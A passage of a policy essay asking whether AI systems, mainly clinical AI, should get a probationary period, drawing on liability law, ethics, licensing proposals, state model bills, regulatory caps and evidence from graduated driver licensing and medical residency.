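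A company can also escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, which may exclude harm done during testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for separate liability rules after incidents involving AI agents, some before commercial release. The EU withdrew its planned AI liability directive, and members of the European Parliament are split over reviving such rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). One Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

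### People who never agreed to take part

The ethical case for one standard is about whether anyone should impose the extra risk at all, while the law mostly determines who pays after an injury.

In *Medical Learning Curves and the Kantian Ideal* (2005), the philosophers Pierre Le Morvan and Barbara Stock start from the Kantian principle that doctors should always treat patients as ends in themselves and never only as a means. But doctors can learn some skills only by practising on living patients, and they are worse at those skills at first. Some patients therefore get worse care so that a doctor can learn. Le Morvan and Stock consider several ways of reconciling this with Kant's principle and reject them all. They conclude that medical practice conflicts with the ideal, which leaves open whether the practice or the ideal should change.

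Doctors seem to feel the conflict when they become patients. King cites a survey of final-year emergency medicine residents in which more than 72% of respondents wouldn't let an unsupervised resident treat them for a serious condition. He also quotes the surgeon Atul Gawande, who was still a trainee when his baby son needed heart surgery. Gawande chose a senior cardiologist for the follow-up care over the trainee who had spent the most time with the child, and admitted that this wasn't fair. He observed that residents have the most responsibility in clinics whose patients are often poor or uninsured. An AI probation could easily repeat this pattern if people with money kept seeing doctors while everyone else was treated by the AI on probation.

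The Kantian objection is to giving patients worse care so that the developer can learn. It is weaker when the system already meets the ordinary standard, because the developer can then learn from patients' cases without making their care worse.

Patients can at least refuse, if somebody tells them about the trial and they have somewhere else to go, but a bystander can't. Suppose a city lets a company test delivery robots that hit people more often than human couriers do, and in the first month one of them knocks over a cyclist. She never ordered a parcel or signed anything. The company might say that it didn't use her as a means, because it didn't want her to be hit and would have preferred that she stay at home. But it wanted its robots to meet real cyclists so that they could learn to avoid them, which made her part of the training whether or not she knew it.

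Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, offers a more practical test in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society and lists 16 conditions for an acceptable one. Several of them bear directly on the cyclist:

| Condition | How it applies to her |
|---|---|
| There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks | Not met if tests on a closed track would have revealed the fault |
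| The people exposed know about the experiment | Street signs might be enough |
| They can influence how it runs | Only through local politics |
| They can withdraw | Only by avoiding the streets the robots use |
| A democratically legitimate body approves it | The city council can do this |
| Harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated | Possible for a broken wrist, much harder for a brain injury |

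Individual consent is unworkable for a technology that affects a whole city, since one objector could block it for everyone. Approval by an elected council is a reasonable substitute, but it doesn't let the cyclist opt out. Van de Poel also asks that the risks be contained and that the experiment grow gradually. None of his conditions requires a new technology to be as safe as a mature one, so a careful trial with a higher error rate could in principle meet them. His framework therefore supports the single standard less strongly than the Kantian argument does.

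Supporters of early tolerance can reply that the cyclist shares in the benefit. Suppose couriers injure 10 in every 100,000 residents a year, while the robots injure 12 in the first year and then 6 a year for the next ten years. Over the 11 years, a resident's risk falls from 110 in 100,000 to 72. If the company also pays in full for every injury, a resident seems to have little reason to object.

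That is a good reply for people who stay for the whole 11 years. But a tourist who visits in the first year, or a patient who has only one operation in their life, gets the extra risk and none of the later safety. The calculation also assumes the robots improve on schedule. If they stayed at 12, each resident's risk would rise to 132. Compensation helps the people who are hurt, but for some injuries no payment is enough.

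### When harm can't be undone

Permanent harm is also central to the economic argument for going slowly. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a new technology may turn out to be dangerous, and some of the industries that have adopted it may then be unable to go back to the old one. Each year that passes without the danger appearing makes it less likely, so society has a reason to wait, especially in industries that couldn't switch back.

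Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance the technology is dangerous and that, if it is, the danger has a 50% chance of appearing each year. The chance of trouble in the first year is then 10%. Hospitals that adopted the technology would gain 10 units of benefit that year but permanently lose 150 if the danger appeared. Their expected loss is 15, so they should wait. If no danger appears that year, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 11%, and the chance of trouble in the second year to about 5.6%. The expected loss is then about 8, so the hospitals should adopt it. An office that would lose 20 by switching back should have adopted the technology at the start, because its expected loss was only 2.

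The result depends on how society is assumed to learn about the technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns as time passes, however few people use the technology. In Gans's model, society learns through use, so the hospitals would gain nothing by waiting if everyone else waited too.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model also concerns the adoption of a technology across an economy, and mainly the risk of misuse, so a regulator can't use it to decide what error rate to accept from a particular product. But it gives a reason to be stricter where mistakes are permanent and to allow more early use where people can easily undo them.

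### Systems that are better than what people have now

A single standard can hurt people if it keeps out a system that is better than the care they have. Imagine a rural hospital with no radiologist at weekends, where the emergency doctors read X-rays themselves and miss 12% of fractures. A radiologist would miss 4%, and a new AI misses 6%. If the regulator insists on a radiologist's accuracy, the hospital can't use the AI, and 120 of every 1,000 patients with a fracture will go home without a diagnosis instead of 60.

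Supporters of one standard can answer that the regulator is using the wrong comparison. The job is to read X-rays when no radiologist is available, and the hospital already lets emergency doctors do that job with a 12% miss rate. The AI should have to meet the same standard, which it does easily. If an AI that misses only 3% becomes available later, the regulator can raise the standard for everyone, including the doctors and the older AI.

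This answer works only if somebody checks what the AI is being compared with, because every company would like regulators to compare its product with no service at all. An AI that passes the comparison on weekends, when the hospital has no radiologist, should fail it on weekdays, when a radiologist is there. The hospital might also stop looking for a weekend radiologist once the AI arrived, and then cite the vacancy as its reason for needing the AI.

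The harder case is an AI that misses 15% of fractures now but might miss 3% after a year of use. A single standard rules it out, even at weekends. Supporters of that standard accept that later patients may wait longer for the better version, because for every 1,000 people with broken bones, using the AI now would mean sending home another 30 whose fractures the emergency doctors would have found.

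## The case for keeping the standard and restricting what the system may do

A system that isn't good enough to work alone may still be good enough to work with somebody checking it. If an AI gets 8% of its prescription decisions wrong, and a clinician catches three-quarters of those mistakes without adding new ones, 2% of the final decisions are wrong. A regulator with a 3% limit could approve the pair without raising the limit, and refuse to let the AI work alone until its own error rate falls below 3%.

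On this middle position, the error standard applies to the care patients receive, and human review makes up the difference between that standard and the AI's own performance. Keeping the scope narrow and the number of cases small limits the harm if review works less well than hoped, and the regulator lifts these restrictions as evidence accumulates.

Britain may adopt a version of this. According to the government announcement *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, the commission has recommended that the medicines and devices regulator authorise new AI models in stages, which it compared to a learner driver's L-plates. The news site HTN reports that early deployments could go to healthcare providers that show they are ready for AI, with extra risk controls. The comparison is apt because learner drivers in England are supervised but still owe other road users the ordinary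 standard of care.

### Licensing AI like a junior clinician

American regulators mostly treat medical AI as a device. The Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, most of them for narrow tasks (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues, 2025). Device clearance is poorly suited to a system that interprets lab results, suggests antibiotics and answers patients' questions, especially if one company built the underlying model and another adapted it. The same paper, *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, proposes licensing such systems much as states license nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who do some things alone and others only under supervision.

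Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, has published a detailed proposal for licensing clinical AI. An AI would first pass tests of specific competencies, then work under supervision at accredited health systems in a kind of "residency". Its licence would specify which tasks it may do, for which patients and with how much supervision. Each hospital could allow it to do less than the licence permits, and could switch it off if its results fell below local thresholds. The AI would take updated tests every year, and a board would review its clinical results.

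"Digital boards" would handle complaints. They could put a system on probation, require a patch, or suspend or revoke its licence. They would also keep a public database of disciplined models. This probation is a penalty for a system that has already qualified, so the residency is the closer match to a probationary period.

The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable while the system holds a restricted licence or does risky work. Liability would shift to the developer once the system does lower-risk work more independently. This gives supervisors a strong reason to check the system's work carefully, but it also means that the developer could have less to lose from a mistake during the residency, when its product is least proven, than the doctor who failed to spot it.

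Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard have made a similar proposal that includes supervised practice and regular assessments, Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*.

### One rural clinic

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) applies the idea to AI that makes care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. Alon Bergman described in an interview with Penn LDI how the framework would work in a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its physicians.

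The AI first has to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination and on any relevant specialist exams. This is a higher bar than people face, since many candidates who score below the median still become doctors. But exam questions list the relevant symptoms, whereas a doctor has to find them out from the patient, who may not mention chest pain until the end of the visit.

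The AI then starts seeing patients at the clinic while human clinicians review its cases, and it must perform adequately over a set number of them. After 300 reviewed cases without a dangerous error, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1 in 100, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a dangerous error.

If the AI passes, it receives a licence for that clinic and a defined set of tasks. It might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician. Someone who now waits weeks or drives for hours could have an online visit instead. The AI might handle a routine complaint immediately, and would hand over anything that looked serious or fell outside its scope.

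The licence runs for one or two years, with monitoring throughout, and then needs renewing. Letting the AI prescribe alone would presumably require a wider licence and new evidence, because good history-taking doesn't show that it can choose a safe dose. Bergman also wants each health system to test the AI on its own patients. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning tool, to show that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good results elsewhere.

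A clinic that has lost its doctors will have difficulty finding reviewers. At five minutes a case, reviewing 3,000 cases would take 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. Doctors elsewhere could do it remotely, but they would have less time for their own patients. Bergman accepts that only largely unsupervised AI could close a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians. The scheme therefore achieves its main purpose only when supervision ends, so regulators will face pressure to end it early.

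Two of the three authors, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, disagree about where this should lead. Wachter expects the best care to come from physicians aided by AI, and has called AI-only care medicine's "economy class". *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, which Emanuel co-wrote, rejects that view and argues that when an AI outperforms doctors, their corrections are likely to make its results worse. Both can support the licence because a supervised trial could help show which of them is right.

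### The model bills

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a bill for state legislatures, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), that also starts with a provisional licence but makes most of the restrictions optional. The bill rests on the access argument. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model laws among state legislators, has posted a nearly identical draft called the *Clinical AI Services Act*. Drafts become official ALEC policy only if legislators on its board approve them.

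The bill would license companies as a new type of healthcare provider, with four levels of autonomy:

- L0 is for exempt tools whose makers want a licence anyway.
- L1 is for systems that advise on critical or urgent conditions.
- L2 is for systems that act under a licensed human who can intervene.
- L3 is for systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without a human reviewing each case.

New companies would normally hold a provisional licence for at least two years, though the state's licensing director could end the period early for one that has clearly met the benchmarks. A full licence requires performance at least as good as that of a reasonably prudent human in the same or a similar specialty. The bill keeps the human standard of care during the provisional period too, but it lowers some other requirements:

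| Requirement | During the provisional period | Lower than usual? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | That of a reasonable human provider in the specialty | No |
| Compensation for financial loss | Full | No |
| Compensation for pain and suffering | Limited, except after gross negligence, recklessness or wilful misconduct | Yes |
| Official approval before treating patients | Needed, unless the director misses a deadline | Sometimes |
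| Human review of an L3 system's cases | Only if the director demands it | The director decides |
| A cap on patient numbers | Only if the director sets one, and with exceptions | The director decides |

A company can apply for L3 straight away, so its system could treat patients unsupervised from the first day if the director chose not to require review. By contrast, Bergman's rural clinic couldn't skip the supervised stage.

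The exceptions to the caps are broad. Limits on area and patient numbers don't apply to consenting patients whom a physician refers or certifies as having a high need. These include people with several chronic illnesses, people who live where doctors are scarce, and anyone who can't see a suitable clinician soon enough. Limits on the system's scope and any requirement for physician review still protect these patients. But caps with these exceptions might not restrain the company much, and they would protect some of the sickest patients least.

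The director has 30 days to check that an application is complete and then 90 days to decide, or 120 if it needs a full ethics review. If the director misses the deadline, the company can obtain a provisional licence by swearing that it meets the minimum requirements for safety, insurance and reporting. That licence lasts until the director decides, up to a maximum of 90 days. Companies can fairly complain about regulators who never answer, but this remedy could let a system treat patients before anyone has examined it because the director's office is understaffed.

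Tightening the rules later would be hard. A general rule that materially restricts these companies needs six votes from a nine-member advisory board, whose members the governor appoints and can dismiss at will. The director must also show that the rule is the least restrictive way to address a risk to patients. The bill requires companies to keep each version of their system for two years so that auditors can replay its decisions. But it exempts parts that the company can't access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model, and in many products that would be the part that made the decision.

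Versions of the bill failed in Iowa and Idaho in 2026, and the institute posted a revised one in September, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). Iowa Public Radio (2026) reported that the institute's lobbyist was the only person to speak for the Iowa bill. A lobbyist for independent physicians objected to losing a trained human as a safety check while the models are so new.

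### Is a licence the right tool?

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye responded to Bressman's proposal in an accompanying *JAMA Internal Medicine* editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. They called the proposal "a clever thought experiment" and liked its flexibility, but pointed out that someone would have to assess how each model might cause harm before it reached patients, so some central regulation would probably have to continue. They also thought it was unclear who should be liable for the AI's errors, and doubted whether licensing boards could acquire the necessary expertise.

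Bressman's scheme partly addresses the first doubt by leaving pre-release assessment to the FDA. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel propose a federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, which could gather expertise in one place instead of spreading it across 50 states.

Nonalgorithmic reports that the American Medical Association (AMA) has since proposed dividing liability according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would be responsible for an AI system's design, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise. A physician with 20 seconds to check each case would presumably bear less of the blame than under Bressman's scheme. The AMA agrees that AI should earn clinical authority through evidence, but it would authorise a system for a defined function rather than treat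 it as a practitioner.

Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, also resists comparing AI agents with clinicians. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026), he argues that an AI agent is a product sold for profit and can affect more people in a day than any clinician. A newly licensed doctor might see 20 patients a day, which limits the harm a bad one can do. Software has no similar limit, so an AI licence needs an explicit cap on the number of patients to be as restrictive as a doctor's.

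### Why a hard limit might work best

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, give a mathematical argument for such a cap. They model a company that develops or rolls out a technology that could be beneficial or harmful. The company privately learns more as it proceeds, and it wants to go further than the regulator would want, perhaps because other people bear part of the damage. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn, or how quickly, so it looks for the rule with the best worst-case result.

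That rule sets a fixed fee for taking part, adds no charge as use grows, and puts a hard limit on total use.

In an invented example, for every extra thousand patients, an AI company gains 1 unit if its product is safe and loses 2 if it is harmful, while the public gains 1 if it is safe and loses 10 if it is harmful. The company will want to expand as long as it thinks the chance of harm is below 1 in 3, but the public would want it to stop if that chance is above 1 in 11.

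If the company chooses to stop early, it must think the chance of harm is above 1 in 3, and the public would want it to stop too. The regulator can leave that decision to the company, and shouldn't charge it for each extra patient, since that might make it abandon a good product. But if the company wants to continue, the regulator learns only that the company puts the chance of harm below 1 in 3, which could mean 1% or 30%. A hard limit protects the public in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how confident the company is.

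A company's confidence is a particularly poor guide when the harm would come as a rare disaster, because every month without one makes the company more optimistic, even if the product is dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that this pattern produces the worst outcomes, and that the possible loss can grow indefinitely unless there is a limit. A flat tax on each unit of use doesn't prevent this, but a tax that rises steeply enough does. *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026) similarly finds that a regulator's uncertainty favours controlling quantity in industries whose production harms others.

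The regulator sets the limit at the amount of use that maximizes the sum of its own expected benefit and the company's, based on what both believe at the start. The fee equals what the company expects to gain from use up to that limit. If the regulator learns more later, it should raise or lower the limit to match its own beliefs. At the rural clinic, the AI would see more patients when the regulator has checked its results, however confident the developer was beforehand.

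A hard limit sometimes holds back a technology that both sides would want to expand if they could share what they knew. The model also assumes nobody can reverse the development and that making companies pay for harm afterwards can't fully correct their incentives. The case for a hard limit is weaker for a product a regulator can easily withdraw.

The model supports caps more clearly than case-by-case review. Making the developer pay a doctor to check every case works like a charge per patient, which Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule avoids. But their model leaves out the main reason to pay the doctor, which is to catch errors.

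### A staged release by an AI company

AI companies also restrict new systems without a regulator telling them to. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models, and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, as the company explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

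Anthropic first restricted who could use the model, and later what the public could use it for. It was worried that a very capable system would help attackers, so this was not a probation for a system that made too many mistakes. But like a probation, limiting access gave people time to prepare while the possible harm was smaller.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether two months was the right length. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anthropic also decided for itself when to widen access, and a company in that position has commercial reasons to move quickly. The medical proposals give the decision to someone else for that reason.

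### Reviewers who approve by habit

A supervised trial can fail if the supervisors stop paying attention. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) summarises work by Price, who warns that clinicians tend to trust an AI's recommendation and ignore evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. Heavy workloads make this worse, particularly in poorly funded settings, where the access argument for AI is also strongest.

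Even attentive doctors may have reasons to go along with the AI. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst in a patient's thyroid that an AI tool flags as probably cancer. Accepting the AI's answer could lead to unnecessary and harmful treatment. Overruling it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and risking liability if the AI was right. The paper concludes that clinicians can't be a reliable failsafe, and that relying on them moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

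When reviewers approve decisions out of habit, the record of the AI's errors also becomes less reliable. If an AI makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases and careful reviewers catch 60 of them, the record shows an error rate of 6%, and 20 errors reach patients. If tired reviewers catch only 20, the record shows an error rate of 2%, and 60 errors reach patients. The lower recorded rate makes the AI seem closer to qualifying for fewer restrictions, even though three times as many wrong decisions reach patients.

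A regulator can check for this by adding simulated cases with known errors to the reviewers' queue. If the reviewers catch only a quarter of the planted errors and reported 20 real ones, there were probably about 80 real errors. Reviewers could also record their own decision before seeing the AI's, at least for a sample of cases. This takes longer, but it stops them from simply agreeing with the AI.

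Utah officials have drafted a bill for 2027 that counts a review as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect. The draft also lists five things that don't count. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that the draft doesn't protect companies from malpractice claims either. A legal definition makes it easier to punish reviewers who approve everything without reading it, but it can't keep them alert through 200 cases a day.

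### Less use, less evidence

Restricting a system slows the collection of evidence needed to justify lifting the restrictions. Doctronic's 2,317 requests are too few to learn much about rare harms. Even if reviewers had carefully checked every request and found no dangerous errors, the true error rate could still be about 1 in 770. Using the system in more clinics would produce evidence faster without expanding what the AI may do, but it would also require more reviewers.

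A good record in a trial that excludes complicated patients also shows little about how the system would treat them. If a nurse calls every patient the next day, the results reflect the nurse's work as well as the AI's. A regulator could address both problems by relaxing one restriction at a time. For example, it might admit patients with kidney disease while keeping full review, and reduce the review only once the results for those patients were good. This takes longer than lifting every restriction at once, but if errors increase, the regulator has a much better idea why.

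Lifting restrictions also requires a standard to judge the results against, and for many tasks nobody has agreed on one. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). A regulator could start a restricted trial without an answer but would have no principled way to decide when to end the restrictions.

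## What probation for human drivers and doctors relaxes

Learner drivers and junior doctors are the usual precedents for letting an AI system start work before it has fully proved itself. Both make more mistakes than experienced people, but the rules for them mostly relax the entry requirement rather than the error standard. Beginners can practise on real roads and real patients before they are fully qualified, but they are restricted and supervised, and some rules punish their mistakes sooner than anyone else's.

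### How graduated licensing works

New Zealand introduced the first full graduated licensing scheme for drivers in 1987, and similar schemes have since spread across Australasia and North America, according to *Pathways linking car transport for young adults and the public health*. *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents* describes two restricted stages before the full licence:

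- A learner may drive only with a fully licensed adult in the car.
- An intermediate driver may drive alone, but not in the riskiest conditions, which usually means late at night or with young passengers.
- A full licence removes these restrictions.

Some places also have stricter alcohol rules for beginners. Quebec combined its 1997 reform with a zero alcohol limit for learners and newly qualified drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Introducing a minimum learning period for learner drivers (category B driving licence)* (2026).

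Northern Ireland began its own scheme on 1 October 2026, described in the Department for Infrastructure's *Green light for Graduated Driver Licensing from October* (2026). New learners must spend at least six months learning and keep a logbook before they can take the driving test. For two years after passing, they must display a plate that marks them as new drivers, and those under 24 face limits on carrying passengers between 11pm and 6am. The scheme also removes the 45 mph limit for learners and new drivers, which had prevented learners from practising at 60 mph under supervision.

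Learners may drive before they have passed the driving test, but a learner who runs a red light commits the same offence as anyone else.

Supervised stages can also let people avoid the test. Irish learner drivers could stay on the road for years by renewing their permits, and 73,000 were on at least their third permit when the government closed the loophole, according to The Irish Times' *Loophole enabling drivers to stay on roads without taking test finally closed* (2026). The government had first planned to close it 13 years earlier.

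### New drivers lose their licences sooner

In Britain, new drivers lose their licence if they reach six penalty points within two years of passing the test, as the government's *Penalty points (endorsements)* explains. Other drivers usually face a ban only if they reach 12 points within three years, according to its *Driving disqualifications*. Using a hand-held phone at the wheel normally carries six points, so a new driver can lose their licence for one offence that would put an experienced driver halfway to a ban.

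The new driver's penalty is milder in one respect. A driver who reaches 12 points faces a ban of at least six months, whereas a new driver who loses a licence can apply for a provisional one and drive under supervision, but must pass both the theory and practical tests again to regain a full one.

It makes sense to act sooner against beginners. If a driver gets six penalty points after 15 clean years, those points are probably an exception, but a new driver's six points may be most of the evidence about how they drive. A regulator could treat AI the same way and suspend a new system after half as many serious errors as it would take to suspend an established one.

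The drawback of a low threshold is that some acceptable systems will be suspended through bad luck. Suppose an acceptable system makes two serious errors a year on average, and the errors occur independently. If the regulator suspends established systems after six errors in a year, an acceptable one has about a 2% chance of suspension. If it suspends new systems after three, the chance rises to 32%. That would be harsh if suspension were permanent, but it's tolerable if suspension means returning to supervised work and retaking the test, as it does for British drivers.

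### Beginners still crash more

Drivers aged 17 to 24 hold 6% of licences in Britain but were involved in 24% of fatal and serious collisions in 2024, the Department for Transport reports. Per mile travelled, they were about five times as likely to be killed or seriously injured as drivers in their early fifties. Inexperience is only part of the reason, because young people also take more risks, and British crash statistics don't separate new drivers from other young ones.

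Someone who favours early tolerance for AI could fairly argue that licensing new drivers relaxes the error standard in practice. The law requires everyone to drive competently, but the state licenses new drivers who, as a group, will kill and injure more people per mile than the drivers already on the road.

However, governments try to reduce the extra crashes. In early 2026, the Department for Transport consulted on a minimum time between the theory test and the driving test. A separate proposal would lower the alcohol limit for new drivers to 20 mg per 100 ml of blood, according to GB News' *Labour warned of new motoring laws*. The general limit in England and Wales is 80 mg. Governments accept the extra risk that remains after such measures, mainly because nobody has found another way to produce experienced drivers.

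### Do the restrictions produce better drivers?

Graduated licensing reduces crashes among the youngest drivers. Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling reviewed 34 studies of 21 programmes in *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, a Cochrane review with searches up to 2009. Crash rates fell in every place studied. The programmes differed too much to combine the results, but in five studies of 16-year-olds, the median fall in the first year was 15.5% (range 8% to 27%).

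Stricter programmes seem to work better. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* compared American states from 1996 to 2007, using the crash rates of drivers aged 30 to 59 to account for other changes on the roads. States whose laws the researchers rated "good" had 30% fewer fatal crashes among 15- to 17-year-olds than states with "poor" laws, and states with "fair" laws had 11% fewer.

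Many of these studies measure crashes per head of population, including teenagers who don't drive. A rule that delays licences or keeps teenagers at home in the evening can therefore lower the rate without improving anybody's driving. This appears to have happened in Wisconsin, where crashes among 16-year-olds fell by 13.8%. *Graduated driver licensing in Wisconsin* attributes the fall to reduced exposure rather than safer driving. It found that the young drivers who crashed were no less likely to be at fault than before, though they more often had an adult in the car and less often carried several teenage friends.

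Evidence that the Department for Transport collected for its consultation fits this explanation. When American states introduced a minimum learning period, fatal crashes among 16- and 17-year-olds fell by 7%. When they introduced a minimum number of supervised driving hours, there was no significant change. A teenager who has to wait six more months for a licence can't crash while driving alone during those months, even if they get no extra practice.

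If restrictions mostly postpone experience, some of the harm may be postponed too. Masten, Foss and Marshall tested this with fatal crashes across all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1986 to 2007. The State of Connecticut (2011) reprinted their summary from the medical journal *JAMA*. They compared periods when a state restricted both night driving and passengers with periods when states did neither:

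| Age | Average rate of fatal crashes (per 100,000 people a year) | Difference under the stronger rules | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.2 | −26% | −35% to −16% |
| 17 | 36.9 | −9% | −17% to +1% |
| 18 | 46.2 | +12% | +1% to +23% |
| 19 | 44.0 | +5% | −2% to +13% |
| 16 to 19 combined | | −3% | −8% to +3% |

The percentage increase at 18 is smaller than the decrease at 16, but 18-year-olds have more fatal crashes to begin with. At the average rates, the percentages amount to about seven fewer fatal crashes per 100,000 people at 16 and between five and six more at 18. Across all four ages, the study couldn't rule out that the stronger rules made no difference.

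Even so, Marshall insisted that the programmes work, according to the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers* (2011). He and Foss wanted research into how to extend the benefit to older teenagers.

The stronger rules could increase deaths at 18 in at least two ways. Drivers may reach that age with less practice at night or with friends in the car, then start doing both at once. Or more teenagers may wait until 18 to get a licence, because in most American states the rules no longer apply at that age. In the second case, teenagers would be avoiding the probation, and extending it to older beginners could help.

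Ohio offers some evidence for the second explanation. Applicants under 18 there need six months with a permit, 24 hours of classes, eight hours with a driving school and 50 hours of practice. At 18, they need none of these. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) followed people who first took the state's driving test in 2018. Those who got their licence at 18 had 180 crashes per 1,000 drivers in their first year, the highest rate of any age group up to 24, compared with 130 for those who got it at 16.

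Part of that gap comes from differences between the people, such as the higher crash rate among applicants from poorer areas. After allowing for income, education, test results and time with a permit, Walshe and colleagues still found 19% fewer crashes among those who started at 16. They couldn't separate the effect of the extra training from other differences between people who get a licence at 16 and people who wait. About one American driver in three gets a first licence at 18 or later, according to the AAA Foundation's *Older Novice Driver Crashes in New Jersey* (2017). Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues note in *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* (2018) that Australian schemes typically cover everyone under 25, so they leave out fewer new drivers.

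The increase at 18 may not be real. The IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by American insurers, says earlier studies conflicted but the most recent work finds that graduated licensing doesn't raise crash rates among older teenagers. The newest studies it cites are from 2014 and 2016.

The Wisconsin result is probably more useful for AI than the dispute about 18-year-olds. It shows that probation can reduce harm without making the beginner better, so a drop in errors during a restricted trial is weak evidence that the restrictions can safely end.

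### Supervising junior doctors

American hospitals restrict beginners mainly through supervision. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which sets the rules for residency programmes, recognises three levels of supervision. Under direct supervision, a senior doctor is with the resident for the key parts of the patient's care, or watches remotely as it happens. Under indirect supervision, the senior doctor is immediately available to advise or step in, but isn't watching. Under oversight, the senior doctor reviews the care afterwards and gives feedback.

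First-year residents start under direct supervision, with the senior doctor in the room. After that, the level of supervision depends on the resident and the task. The same resident might treat a chest infection with review only afterwards, but need a surgeon beside them for an operation. Utah's plan for Doctronic also moves from review beforehand to review afterwards, but it does so after a set number of patients, while a residency programme has to judge whether each resident is ready.

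Supervision continues after residency. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, requires a focused review whenever a hospital gives a doctor a new privilege, meaning permission to perform a particular kind of treatment there. The hospital decides in advance what to examine and for how long. Colleagues might observe the doctor's first few operations, read the records or talk to the nurses who were present.

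The review applies even to a surgeon who has performed the same operation for 20 years at another hospital. That record gets the surgeon the privilege, but the new hospital still checks the first cases because the staff and equipment are unfamiliar. The surgeon gets no allowance for errors during the review. This may be a better model than residency for an AI that has done well at one hospital and is moving to another, since the AI doesn't have to start again as a beginner but somebody still has to watch its first cases.

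### The July effect

Most new medical residents in the United States start in July, when the previous year's trainees also move up to jobs with more responsibility. If supervision made up for all of their inexperience, patients would do no worse in July than in June. Researchers call any rise in harm at this time the July effect.

*July Effect*, a 2011 review of 39 studies by Young, Ranji and colleagues, concluded that deaths do rise and hospitals become less efficient. In the largest and best-designed studies, deaths rose by 4% to 12%, according to PulmCCM's *Beware the Ides of July*. In a hospital where 3% of patients normally die, that would mean 12 to 36 extra deaths for every 10,000 patients.

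*A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* examined 19 studies of the start of the academic year. Fourteen of them, mostly about surgery, found no difference in patient outcomes. Of the other five, one found a higher death rate in July that fell as the year went on, and another found more preventable complications but no increase in deaths.

Many of the studies were too small to find an effect of this size. *Early In-Hospital Mortality following Trainee Doctors' First Day at Work* points out that most of the American ones covered only one hospital or a few in the same region. Researchers would need about 80,000 patients from July and another 80,000 from a different month to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8% relative rise in a 3% death rate. Large studies find the effect more often. *Insights into temporal patterns of hospital patient safety* reports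 that one study, which covered about a fifth of American hospitals over five years, found longer stays and more deaths when residents changed over. Psychiatric News reports that in the 2011 review, the better studies were also more likely to find a rise in deaths.

Even a nationwide study can be inconclusive if it covers only one condition. *A nationwide retrospective study of the July effect* examined patients with bleeding in the upper digestive tract. Their odds of dying were 10% higher in July, but the confidence interval ran from 14% lower to 40% higher. That interval includes increases of 4% to 12%, so the researchers went too far in suggesting that the changeover doesn't add to the risk of death.

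The effect also seems to vary between treatments. *The impact of academic calendar cycle on coronary artery bypass outcomes* found that early in the academic year, heart bypass patients in teaching hospitals had slightly more complications but 10% lower odds of dying. Senior surgeons may watch more closely when the trainees are new, though the study doesn't establish that. *Impact of Starting an Emergency Medicine Residency Program on Overall Mortality Rate* reports that a review of 132 studies found patients did no better or worse in teaching hospitals than elsewhere over the year as a whole. So hospitals can train beginners without obvious harm to patients overall, even if patients at some of them do worse in July.

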